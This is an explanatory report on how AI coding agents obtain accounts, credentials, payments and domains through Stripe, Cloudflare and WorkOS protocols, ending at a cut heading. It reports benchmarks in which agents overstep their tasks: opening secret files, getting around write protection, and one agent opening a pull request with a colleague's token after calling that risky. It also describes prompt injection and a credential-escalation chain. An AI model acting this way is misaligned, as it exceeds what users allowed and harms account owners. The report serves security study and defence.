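# How AI coding agents obtain accounts, credentials, payments and domains, and what a hijacked agent can build with them

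## What a coding agent is and what it needs to put software online

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by repeatedly using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), files and a network connection. It edits the files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again, whereas earlier programming assistants suggested lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used examples.

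Since the spring of 2026, some agents have also been able to put the software they write online. They open an account with a hosting company, receive a key to it, pay for a server, register a web address and publish the result, often after one human approval at the start. Engineers call this provisioning, which means creating and configuring a resource, such as an account, server, database or domain, at the company that provides it. But an agent works out its next step from the text it reads, and strangers write some of that text, including web pages, bug reports and code. They can therefore mislead a program that is able to acquire resources.

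### The loop

The language model in a coding agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message without a tool call.

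In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's introductory file. The model first outputs a request to print that file. The harness prints it and adds the contents to the next prompt. Further rounds follow until the model returns a message that the diagram is in place. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt grows with each step because the harness resends the earlier messages, tool calls and outputs. (When the text nears the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.) A line from a file read at the third step can therefore still be in the model's input at the fortieth, in the same stream as the user's request. Each message has a role, and the roles have an order of priority, but that order is only guidance on how much weight the model should give the content and does not block anything.

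Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a set of limits on the files and network connections that a command can reach. Other tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking outside services to a model. Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these tools and that each has to enforce its own limits. What an agent can reach therefore depends heavily on which tools its user has connected.

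### From suggesting code to running it

Code completion software has no such loop. It proposes the next few lines, and nothing happens until a person accepts them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) places completion at the bottom of a six-level scale defined by what the software may do alone and what a person still approves.

| Level | What the software does | What a person approves |
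|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion |
| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| L2, multi-file editing | Proposes edits across the whole project | Each set of changes |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests, installations and outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps |
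| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, builds, tests and submits work | The finished outcome, such as a deployed application |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement tasks unprompted | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

Jha and colleagues single out L3 and L4 for their security risks. L3 is the first level at which a flaw can affect the developer's machine, and at L4 a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it. The levels describe a way of working, so the same product can be at L2 for one user and at L4 for another. A user who approves each command sees a domain purchase before it happens, while one who reviews only the finished application finds out afterwards.

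Coding tools moved up this scale in about five years. AI code completion entered mainstream use in 2021, according to Jha and colleagues, with tools such as GitHub Copilot that suggested whole functions. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, let people ask for code in plain language. The Model Context Protocol followed in November 2024, and OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025. Research systems had given models a shell somewhat earlier, but agents with shells became ordinary products in 2025.

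### From source code to a public address

Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can book a court. A coding agent can write the page and run it on the secretary's laptop, but nobody else can open it yet. To publish it, the club needs a computer that is always on and connected to the internet, which it can rent from a hosting company. The host asks for an account, so that it knows who its customer is, and for a means of payment unless the site fits within a free plan.

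The agent must then upload the code through the host's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that other programs may send to the host's systems. Each request includes a token, a string of characters that the host issues and that proves the request comes from the account holder. Once uploaded, the page has a public address, usually under the host's own name. If the club wants its own address, it must register a domain with a registrar, pay a yearly fee and point the domain at the host. The bookings also need a database, perhaps from another company, which would require another account and credential.

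Cloudflare (2026), a large hosting and network company, says an agent needs three things before it can deploy: an account, a way to pay and an API token. Until recently, a person obtained all three. Stripe, a payments company, lists the chores involved on its provisioning service's website: signing up for several services, managing the accounts, securing the keys, moving between dashboards and clicking through configuration pages.

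### The forms that stopped agents

All of those chores are designed for a person at a browser. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, describe "a wall built for humans": a consent page in the browser, a dashboard, a token to copy and paste, and a multi-factor prompt, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. These steps merely annoy a developer at the keyboard, but they stop an agent working in the background because nobody is there to click or read out the code.

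The consent page is part of OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without giving it the password. The user signs in to the service, reviews the access requested and approves it, and the service then issues the program a token for that access. For example, a photo-printing shop can fetch a customer's pictures this way. The procedure depends on a person reading the page and agreeing.

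Card forms posed a different problem because an agent would need the card number to fill one in, and the number would then sit in the prompt with everything else the agent had read. Some of this friction was deliberate, since obstacles to programs also hinder abusive sign-ups. Stripe (2026) reported that bad actors make one in six of the attempted sign-ups at AI services on its network, often to drain free credits.

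Agents that operate a browser can now reach some of these forms. The security firm DataDome sampled traffic from Muse, a personal agent from Meta that drives a browser on a cloud machine, and found that 8.9 per cent of requests went to sensitive pages such as login, account creation and payment forms (Help Net Security, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, 2026). Coding agents also drive browsers. HUMAN Security attributed 8.8 per cent of the agent requests it recorded in October 2026 to the Codex browser application and 5.2 per cent to the Codex extension for Chrome, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Only 1.9 per cent of all agent requests in that data went to checkout or payment pages, and a visit to such a page need not end in an order. Stripe has started to adapt its forms for agents.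 *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how the company sped up purchases that agents make from a browser.

The bigger change of 2026 was letting agents skip the forms. Stripe previewed Stripe Projects in March and opened it to everyone in late April. It lets developers or their agents sign up and pay for hosting, databases and other services with typed commands. Will Gaybrick, Stripe's president of product and business, said that something had gone wrong if AI could solve Nobel-level physics problems but "can't buy a domain". On 30 April, Cloudflare announced that agents could create Cloudflare accounts, start paid subscriptions, register domains and receive API tokens, under a protocol designed with Stripe. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026), published on 19 June, introduced temporary accounts that let an agent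 put a program online before any user has signed up.

People are still involved, mostly at the beginning. Stripe advises developers to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method before they start the session, so that browser windows don't interrupt the agent. Cloudflare still requires a person to accept its terms of service.

### How much of this work agents already do

The most direct figures come from Stripe. In June 2026, Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* reported that agents accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the traffic to Stripe's documentation, after more than tenfold growth during 2025. Agents also made 70 per cent of the API resource requests sent through Stripe's command-line tool. The Stripe Projects catalogue had grown from 32 providers in late April to 49, and by August the hosting company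 Render put it at roughly 50.

These are Stripe's own figures about a product it wants people to adopt. Banna, who leads that product, does not explain how Stripe distinguishes agents' requests from people's. Agents' share of requests is also a poor measure of their share of the work, since an agent in a loop may query the same resource many times where an experienced developer would query it once. The figures do support the modest claim that by mid-2026 agents routinely used tools Stripe had built for developers.

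Banna also wrote that agents were "fully capable" of writing code and connecting it to services such as Stripe's without help. Stripe's later tests suggest that this was an overstatement. In *Stripe evals*, Prasad, Mak and Kurse (2026) gave 14 pairings of model and harness 69 realistic payment-integration tasks in November. The average score was 78.1 per cent, but only 29.4 per cent when a task counted only if the agent met every necessary criterion. GPT-6 Astra with Stripe's plugin did best on that stricter count, at 52.9 per cent. The tests measured the quality of payment code, not the ability to open accounts, so an agent may well be able to put a shop online even if its checkout does not fully work.

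Stripe's newest usage figures concern agents that shop for consumers. Inc. Russia (2026), citing Stripe's chief economist, reported that daily spending through Stripe's wallet for agents rose almost eightyfold between early September and mid-November 2026, though Stripe gave no absolute sums and the starting point was low. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, cites a Stripe executive as saying that about 200 agents use Link, the company's consumer wallet. Travel was the largest spending category. Neither figure measures how many coding agents have opened a hosting account or bought a domain.

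### Access, and who is asking

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as the password to the tennis club's hosting account. A token is a credential for machines, such as the string sent with the club's uploads. It usually has a fixed lifetime and a fixed scope, which is the set of actions it permits. Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) gives an example from the hosting company Vercel, in which an agent that writes a daily revenue report can hold a key that only reads charges. Stripe's default secret key gives access to the whole account, and Vercel said that most applications and agents use it.

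Some access needs no token. Ambient authority is the access a program has because of where it runs, regardless of who asked for the action. For example, a script that resizes photographs on a user's laptop can usually also open that user's private letters. Coding agents have a lot of this access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an installed agent inherits its user's files, credentials and network connection, and then reads text from outside as if that text could not affect what the agent does.

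In a prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a bug report might describe a fault and also contain an order addressed to any agent that opens it. The harness puts both into the same prompt, and nothing in the loop reliably distinguishes the information from the instruction.

Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with its own authority that someone tricks into using it on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote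 the file even though the user had no permission to change it. Hardy, as quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, wrote that such a program "serves two masters and carries some authority from each" and cannot keep them apart. His remedy was to have each request carry its own permission, so that the compiler could have saved the debugging output only where the user was allowed to write.

A coding agent that reads a stranger's bug report is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, between two parties, here the user who installed it and whoever wrote the report. Hegelich and colleagues conclude that little about this is new, and that many serious failures of coding agents are old operating-system faults that agents only speed up. That seems right for the access an agent inherits. The comparison is weaker for provisioning, because Hardy's compiler had a fixed permission and could damage only one folder.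 An agent with a payment method and a catalogue of providers can gain new permissions during a task, including access to accounts and domains that did not exist when its user last checked what it could reach.

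## Credentials an agent inherits from its user or finds

The oldest way for a coding agent to get access to a service is to use its user's existing credentials, which requires no sign-up. Most developers log in to many services from the same laptop, and those logins leave credentials on the disk. An agent started in the developer's shell can use them because it runs with the developer's permissions (ambient authority). *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) points out that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access permissions as its user, including access to secrets and logins.

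### What a developer's machine holds

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists four credentials that agents typically inherit: an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for a package registry (a public library of reusable code). Ganesan proposes hardware-bound keys to replace these credentials, which the paper calls bearer secrets because a service accepts them from whoever presents them, on any machine. Environment files and browser sessions belong on the list too. Nearly all of these let the holder create new resources as well as read existing ones.

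| Credential | What the holder can read | What the holder can create or change |
|---|---|---|
| SSH key, a file that logs the user in to other computers | Files on the servers that accept the key, and often private code | Files and programs on those servers, and new code in repositories |
| Cloud command-line profile | Stored data, logs and settings in the cloud account | Servers, databases and storage and, with enough rights, new users and keys |
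| Repository token | Private code and its history | Code changes, new repositories and automated builds |
| Package-registry token | Private packages | New versions of packages that other people install |
| Environment file, a list of settings for one program | The passwords and keys in the file | Whatever those keys permit, such as charging a card or sending email |
| Browser session | Every page the user can see while signed in | Whatever the user can do on those pages, often including issuing new tokens |

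The cloud profile is the most similar to the provisioning services that appeared in 2026. Anyone who holds it can start a server within minutes, and the account's owner pays. A browser session is also a credential, though less obviously. After a user signs in, the site stores a small file in the browser so that the user doesn't have to re-enter the password on every page. An agent that operates the user's own browser can therefore use any account that is still signed in there.

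Environment files are the hardest for harness designers to handle. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes them from SSH keys and cloud logins, which sit in standard places that a harness can hide. An environment file is also an ordinary part of the project, and the program under development may read its settings from there. Blocking the file therefore stops some normal work, but leaving it readable lets an agent following instructions in an outsider's text read it too.

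The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that once an agent reads a file, any secrets in the file are in the prompt. Secrets can also get into the prompt by accident. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a log in which a debugging command listed the machine's running programs, and one line contained a cloud AI service key that nobody had typed into the conversation or asked for.

A sandbox does not necessarily solve this. In a comparison of ways to confine agents, Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, lists ordinary containers and the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex among those that leave environment variables readable. These settings, which a shell passes to every program it starts, often include keys. However, Zhao is presenting a competing system, and the handbook describes an optional Claude Code setting that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real secret. *Anatomy of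 an Agent Harness* notes that a sandbox may cover only the commands the agent launches, while the harness's own file-reading tool works outside it.

### How one credential leads to another

An agent can reach more than the credentials on the laptop, because some of them give access to others. Suppose a volunteer maintains the tennis club's booking site and also publishes its calendar as a free package, which other clubs use. Her shell holds a repository token that can change the project's code and its automated build, the service that tests each new version and puts it online. The build has its own credentials for publishing the package and updating the site.

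| Credential | Action permitted | New credential gained |
|---|---|---|
| Repository token from the volunteer's shell | Change what the automated build does | The package token and cloud key that the build uses |
| Package token | Publish a new version of the calendar under its trusted name | Tokens and keys on the machines of people who install that version |
| Cloud key with rights over identities | Create another user in the club's cloud account and issue it a key | A second cloud key, which the club did not issue and may not notice |
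| Second cloud key, with rights to start servers and assign roles | Start a server and give it a role in the account | Short-lived credentials that the cloud company supplies to the server for that role |

Every action in the middle column is routine administration. Companies create cloud users for new staff, and maintainers publish new versions. The danger is that the results can outlast the original access. If the club cancels the first cloud key, the second still works until somebody finds and cancels it.

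The chain depends on broad permissions at each step. A repository token that can only read code ends it in the first row. A registry that requires a second proof of identity before each publication can stop it in the next. A cloud key without permission to manage identities may still be used to run up a large bill, but it cannot be used to issue more keys. An agent's reach therefore depends more on whether any of its inherited credentials can create others than on how many it inherits.

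Malicious software has already carried out parts of this chain. Ganesan's review of incidents includes Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program of 2025 and 2026 that stole tokens for GitHub and the package registry npm, then republished itself inside packages that its victims maintained. In another case from 2025, altered versions of the Nx development tool collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using AI command-line tools already installed there to help search for secrets. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) cites a July 2026 campaign that sought cloud tokens, package-manager credentials and environment files, largely the same items as in the first table.

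### Who authorised the access

An agent may have access that its user meant to give, access that happened to be present, or access that somebody left exposed. Discussions of agents and credentials often don't distinguish between these. The agent can do the same things with each kind of access, but who agreed to it and what they agreed to differ.

Sometimes the user gives an agent a credential deliberately. For the experiments in *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code and Codex read-only credentials for a cloud environment and set them investigation tasks in it. Users can be far less careful. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which draws on 230,935 sessions of a security-testing agent, describes users who paste an environment file into the prompt with a short instruction to continue a failed run. The agent then uses the credential at its next step. The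 user has clearly authorised whatever the failed run needed, but may not have meant to hand over every other key in the file.

It is harder to judge whether an agent may use credentials that it merely finds. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) asked agents to move an old database to a new layout and to reuse the existing configuration. The folder contained a file with made-up credentials for the live system. All four agents tested opened the file and copied the credentials into their output instead of referring to them by name. The paper counts this as overreach because the user had not given permission to use those credentials. Reading the file was arguably a fair guess, since "existing configuration" could cover it, but writing the password out in plain text is harder to defend. The user had authorised the migration, but nobody had decided whether the agent should have the password.

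An agent may also find a key that a stranger published in public code by mistake. The owner has not authorised anyone to use it, and the agent's user cannot give permission because the account belongs to someone else. The provider may still accept the key because it checks whether the key is valid, not how the caller got it.

These requests can all look alike to the provider. Ganesan identifies this as a recurring failure, in which services cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it. If an agent uses an inherited token to create a server, the provider records the token's owner as its creator.

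### How many secrets leak in public code

The largest count of exposed credentials comes from GitGuardian, a French company that sells software for finding them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code) on GitHub in 2025, up 34 per cent in a year. The total was 11 million in 2021.

The growth rate for 2025 depends on which 2024 count is used. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), GitGuardian had earlier reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, but its new series gives about 21 million. Measured against the earlier figure, the rise in 2025 would be about a fifth. GitGuardian also counted 1.94 billion public commits on GitHub in 2025, up 43 per cent from the year before, and nearly 22.8 million active developers, up 33 per cent. On the new series, secrets increased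 about as fast as developers and more slowly than commits. The total therefore does not show that the average commit became more dangerous in the year that coding agents spread, although it is alarming.

The mix of secrets changed. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, 81 per cent more than in 2024, including 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. AI applications and agents use these secrets to call models, so the growth of AI software alone would explain some of the increase.

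A leaked secret is useful to an outsider only while it works. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, of which 2,117 (about 9 per cent) were valid. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the protocol, which found that about 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. Fixed keys often have no expiry date, so a leaked one can keep working until somebody cancels it.

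GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, but academic researchers found the same problem before coding agents were common. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study that detected 142,479 passwords in 64,045 GitHub repositories, and a survey in which 30.3 per cent of developers had encountered a leak. An agent that reads public code will therefore come across other people's credentials, some of which still work.

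### Whether agent-written code leaks more

GitGuardian reports that 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits. The higher figure covers commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. GitGuardian found that AI-assisted code as a whole leaked secrets at roughly double the baseline rate. The company cautions against reading the gap as simply a failure of the tool, since developers remain in control.

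*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds the opposite for agents in general. It compares pull requests (sets of changes submitted for a project to accept) from five agents and from people. Hard-coded credentials appeared in 0.9 per cent of the agents' requests and 2.2 per cent of the human ones. The odds for agents were 0.39 times those for people (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.62), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Rates differed widely among the agents, with Claude Code at 3.3 per cent and Codex and Cursor at 0.5 per cent each.

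Both studies put Claude Code's leak rate at a little over 3 per cent, above that of its comparison group, although one counts commits and the other pull requests. They disagree about AI-assisted code as a whole, where the result depends on which tools dominate the sample. Neither comparison shows that the agent caused the leaks. People who use Claude Code may, for example, build more programs that need keys. The evidence supports a warning about Claude Code better than it supports a general claim that agents leak more than people.

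### How often agents use secrets their task did not require

Researchers have mostly measured this with staged tests. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents harmless tasks in folders that also contained lures, such as a backup of credentials, and logged every action outside the task. The benchmark covers about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios, 30 of which concern credentials. In those 30, Claude Code overstepped in 26.7 per cent of runs, Codex CLI in 16.7 per cent, OpenHands in 10.0 per cent and Gemini CLI in 9.3 per cent. Overstepping included opening secret files, searching the user's command history and writing a password into a file.

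Clear instructions reduced overreach of all kinds, though by an uncertain amount. In a separate set of 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with one model overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt did not state what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where many other details also varied.

The database migration comes from *SNARE*, a later benchmark by Qu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one. They ran 10,000 harmless tasks and recorded overreach in 19.51 per cent. Their method favours scenarios in which an agent has already overstepped, and they state that the result is not a rate for ordinary work. Credentials were the most dependable lure, featuring in 12 of the 26 scenarios where at least four-fifths of the agent and model pairings tested overstepped. OpenHands overstepped least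 in the earlier benchmark but most in this one, at 36.16 per cent, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing an agent. Part of the reversal may be due to *SNARE*'s scoring, which also counted any unexpected file that an agent added or removed.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to normal use. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had a second model play the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload some code and open a pull request. The service rejects the user's token, but a valid token belonging to a named colleague is in a nearby file. Three recent models, none of them Claude, each used the colleague's token in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. The rate among agents that saw the token must be higher, because in some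 sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. The same models got around a file's write protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, so their low rate of using the token is weak evidence of general restraint.

In one of these sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that "switching accounts might be risky", then switched anyway and opened the pull request in the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected and asked whether it could close the request, the agent used the colleague's account again to close it. The user had asked for a pull request, but not for one in the colleague's name, and nobody had consulted the colleague.

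## How an agent opens an account and receives a credential

Inherited credentials only let an agent use accounts that already exist. If the user has no account with a suitable provider, the agent needs a new one, and the provider wants reason to believe that a real customer is behind the request. Companies published three ways of handling this between April and June 2026. In the protocol from Stripe and Cloudflare, a platform that already knows the user vouches for them. In auth.md, from the login-software company WorkOS, either the company that runs the agent vouches for the user or the user confirms a code. Cloudflare's temporary accounts don't require anyone to vouch, but they expire after an hour unless someone claims them.

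### A platform vouches for the user

Suppose the tennis club collects its fees through Stripe but has never dealt with a hosting company. The secretary signs in to Stripe's command-line tool, starts a project and asks her coding agent to put the booking page online. The agent then follows the protocol that Cloudflare and Stripe launched on 30 April, which covers discovery, authorisation and payment.

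To discover services, the agent queries a catalogue. Providers supply the entries in a machine-readable format, and the agent chooses among them based on the request and the user's preferences, so the user doesn't need to know which companies sell hosting. In late November 2026, Stripe listed more than 60 providers, including hosts, databases, and email, telephone and remote-browser services.

When the agent asks for a service, Stripe acts as the orchestrator, the platform that vouches for the user to providers and passes credentials and payment between them. Stripe attests to Cloudflare that the request concerns a particular signed-in user. If that user's email address at Stripe already has a Cloudflare account, the user goes through an ordinary OAuth consent page in the browser. If it doesn't, Cloudflare creates an account and returns a token to Stripe's tool without showing anyone a sign-up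 page.

A new customer therefore answers fewer questions than an existing one. This makes sense for Cloudflare, since an existing account may contain live sites and a new one is empty, but it leaves humans least involved when the agent creates a new account.

PostHog, a product-analytics company in Stripe's catalogue, documents a similar exchange from the provider's side. A partner's application sends the user's email address to PostHog's *Provisioning API*. If the address is new, PostHog creates the account at once and sends the user a welcome email with a link for setting a password. Only existing customers see a consent page. In a tutorial, PostHog describes the new account as "created and linked quietly". PostHog also returns a code, which the application must exchange for a token within five minutes. The token lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, which the application can use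 once to obtain a new pair.

The application can obtain a credential that outlasts its one-hour token. While the token is valid, the application can create a project and receive a personal API key for it, and PostHog elsewhere describes personal API keys as long-lived.

At first, an application identified itself to PostHog with the address of a public document on the application's own domain. Anyone can copy a public address into a request, so a later version of PostHog's *Provisioning API* requires applications that create accounts to prove their identity with a private key.

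Other platforms can take Stripe's role. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to act as an orchestrator, and says that a single API call can create an account for a user and return a token. Cloudflare itself has a similar role for the database company PlanetScale, letting Cloudflare customers create and pay for PlanetScale databases without leaving Cloudflare. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, explains that Stripe can vouch for users because it already knows who they are and has their payment details. A provider has to trust the sign-in procedures of each orchestrator it works with.

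Companies can also offer provisioning inside their own platforms. Stripe's guide for them, *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, recommends a sign-up procedure in which the platform authenticates the user, and eligible users can skip the separate Stripe login and its phone code. Stripe still collects the identity details it requires and verifies the email address. The provider then relies on Stripe, which relies partly on the platform.

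### Where a person still acts

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four actions that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. The agent handles the rest, from creating the account to connecting the domain. For a paid service, Stripe sends the provider a payment token in place of the card, with a default spending limit of $100 a month per provider.

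Not all four requirements are firm. Stripe's tool has options for unattended use by scripts and agents. One accepts a provider's terms without asking, and another answers confirmation prompts automatically. With these options, a person may accept the terms only by letting the agent run the tool. Signing in to Stripe is a firmer requirement. Stripe instructs agents to stop if a browser window opens for sign-in, and to run nothing further until the user confirms that it is done.

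Some developers doubted that accounts created this way would really belong to the user. One commenter quoted by InfoQ recalled that the host Fly.io used to create accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service, and that customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io. PostHog avoids this problem by sending a welcome email that lets the user set a password and sign in directly.

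### Where the credential ends up

Stripe's tool keeps an encrypted copy of the provider's token in the project folder and another in Stripe's online store. It also writes the credentials in plain text to the project's environment file, which it restricts so that only the user's account on the machine can open it. This stops other people who use the secretary's computer from reading the file, but her agent can still read it.

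How long a credential works depends on the provider. Stripe's interface for platforms includes an expiry date only if the provider sets one. Once a user links a provider to Stripe, the link stays authorised until someone explicitly removes it, and new projects under the same Stripe account can reuse it. A single approval can therefore support a request made months later for a site that nobody had thought of when the link was approved.

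Separate environments make an accident with the live database less likely. Banna announced in June that developers could keep different credentials for development and for the live product, and that agents would use the development set by default. An agent that went "off-script", Banna wrote, would not reach the live product. However, agents use the same commands as people, including the one that switches environments. Stripe also warns platforms that resources marked as development are not always confined to a test area and can be real infrastructure that costs money. The default therefore does more to protect what the club already has online than to limit what an agent can add.

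### Which of Stripe's rules are enforced

In a file for agents published in May 2026, Stripe instructs them never to read the environment file directly "to discover what's available". They should instead use a listing command, which hides the values unless the caller asks for them. Stripe's instructions also give reading the environment file as one of two ways to obtain credentials, so the rule only covers opening it to see which services exist. This keeps some secrets out of the prompt, but nothing prevents an agent from opening the environment file.

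Stripe words its rule for the Provisioning API more strictly. Platforms must not let a browser, a generated application or a coding agent call the API directly. Requests should come from the platform's own servers, which look up the user's account in a verified record and never take an account number from a model's prompt. Stripe also wants platforms to get fresh approval from the user before creating a project, connecting a provider, creating or changing a resource, or raising a spending limit. If the price or terms change before the request goes out, the platform should show the user the difference and ask again.

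| Rule | What backs it |
|---|---|
| Agents should not open the environment file to see which services exist | A written instruction |
| Agents should show the names of credentials, never their values | A written instruction, and a listing command that hides values by default |
| Other users of the computer cannot read the environment file | File permissions, which the operating system enforces |
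| Only approved platforms may use the Provisioning API | Stripe's list of approved platforms and accounts, and a check of the platform's key |
| A platform's restricted key needs a specific permission to retrieve credentials | Stripe refuses requests from keys without that permission |
| Coding agents must not call the Provisioning API directly | An instruction to the platform |
| A user must freshly approve each new connection or resource | An instruction to the platform |

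Stripe's checks on keys are barriers to outsiders. But a key identifies only the platform, so Stripe cannot tell from it whether the platform's server or an agent running on it sent a request. If a platform leaves its key where an agent can find it, the ban on direct calls depends on the agent obeying it. The approval rule has the same weakness, since Stripe cannot see whether a person clicked.

In the guide, Stripe also tells platforms to treat the catalogue's provider descriptions and terms, and the notes that providers write for language models, as untrusted data that must not trigger requests, choose an account or bypass approval. However, Stripe offers developers who use the command-line tool a command that gathers those notes into one file for the model to read. An agent on a laptop can therefore read these notes without the filtering that Stripe expects of platforms.

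### auth.md, a sign-up procedure that any service can publish

Stripe's catalogue covers only providers that have joined it. On 21 May, WorkOS's *Agent Registration with Auth.md* (2026) announced an alternative that any service can adopt by publishing a few files and handling some extra requests. To find the registration procedure, an agent calls the service without a credential and receives a refusal that includes the address of a metadata file. That file leads to a second one, which lists where to register and what kinds of proof the service accepts.

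A third file, auth.md, is a plain-language companion to these two. It sits at the root of the service's domain and explains how to register, what each scope permits and where to find the terms. WorkOS's *For apps*, the guide for services as it stood in June 2026, treats the structured files as authoritative and the prose as a summary for agents that arrive through documentation or a web search. This is convenient, but it relies on agents following written instructions on a website they have just found. Developers are trying to train agents not to follow instructions in other web text.

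In the first procedure, the company that runs the agent vouches for the user. WorkOS gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor as examples of companies that could do this. The company provides an identity assertion, which is a signed statement from a trusted platform that an agent acts for a named user. The type used here is an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant), whose format comes from a draft internet standard. If the tennis club's agent used this procedure to get a database, the steps would be as follows.

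1. The agent asks the secretary whether it may identify her to the database service.
2. The agent company signs an ID-JAG that is valid for that service only.
3. The agent sends it to the service, which checks the signature against the agent company's published key.
4. The service finds or creates an account for the secretary and signs a registration record of its own.
5. The agent exchanges that record for an access token, which lasts an hour in WorkOS's examples.

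In the third step, the service checks the signature and confirms that the agent company is on its list of trusted issuers. The assertion must name the service as its audience, must not have expired or been used before, and must include a verified email address or phone number. By default, the user must also have signed in with the agent company within the past hour, so that an old session cannot keep producing new assertions. When the access token expires, the agent exchanges the registration record for a new one, until the record also expires.

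The service must take care when matching the user to an account. If it has linked this user and agent company before, it uses the same account. If the email address matches an existing customer but no link exists, WorkOS tells the service to make the user sign in and confirm before linking them. Otherwise, any trusted agent company could take over a victim's account by issuing an assertion with the victim's email address. If no customer matches, the service may create an account immediately. As in the Stripe protocol, the extra check protects existing customers, and opening a new account requires only the user's consent at the start.

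### The six-digit code

Some agents run on platforms that don't issue assertions, and some services don't trust the platforms that do. For these cases, auth.md has a second procedure, in which the user confirms a six-digit code. WorkOS has published two versions of this procedure, which pass the code in opposite directions.

At launch, in the version of 22 May that WorkOS's *auth.md* sets out in diagrams, the agent gave the service an email address, and the service emailed that address a link to a page with the code. The user read the code to the agent, which submitted it. By June, WorkOS had reversed the code's direction in its guide. The service now gives the code to the agent, which shows it to the user with a link. The user signs in on the service's own page and types the code there, while the agent checks with the service every few seconds to see whether the user has finished. WorkOS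 recommends that the code expire within ten minutes and that the service limit wrong guesses, because six digits are easy to guess given enough attempts.

The June version seems better, since banks have spent years telling customers never to read such codes to anyone. It also sends the user through the service's normal sign-in, where the service can ask for a second proof of identity. But WorkOS's own product did not adopt this version. In September 2026, its *Agent Registration* still described a page that shows the code to the signed-in user, who reads it back to the agent. Users may therefore meet both versions at different services, with no simple rule for which way to pass a code.

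In both versions, the service accepts the confirmation only from someone signed in under the email address the agent gave, so a third party who intercepts the code cannot attach the agent to another account.

According to WorkOS's product documentation, the service can issue the agent either a short-lived access token or a durable API key that the agent stores, and it sets how long either lasts. Once a user has confirmed the code, the access token identifies both the agent's registration and the user who authorised it. This partly addresses Ganesan's complaint that services cannot tell agents and users apart.

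### Starting anonymously

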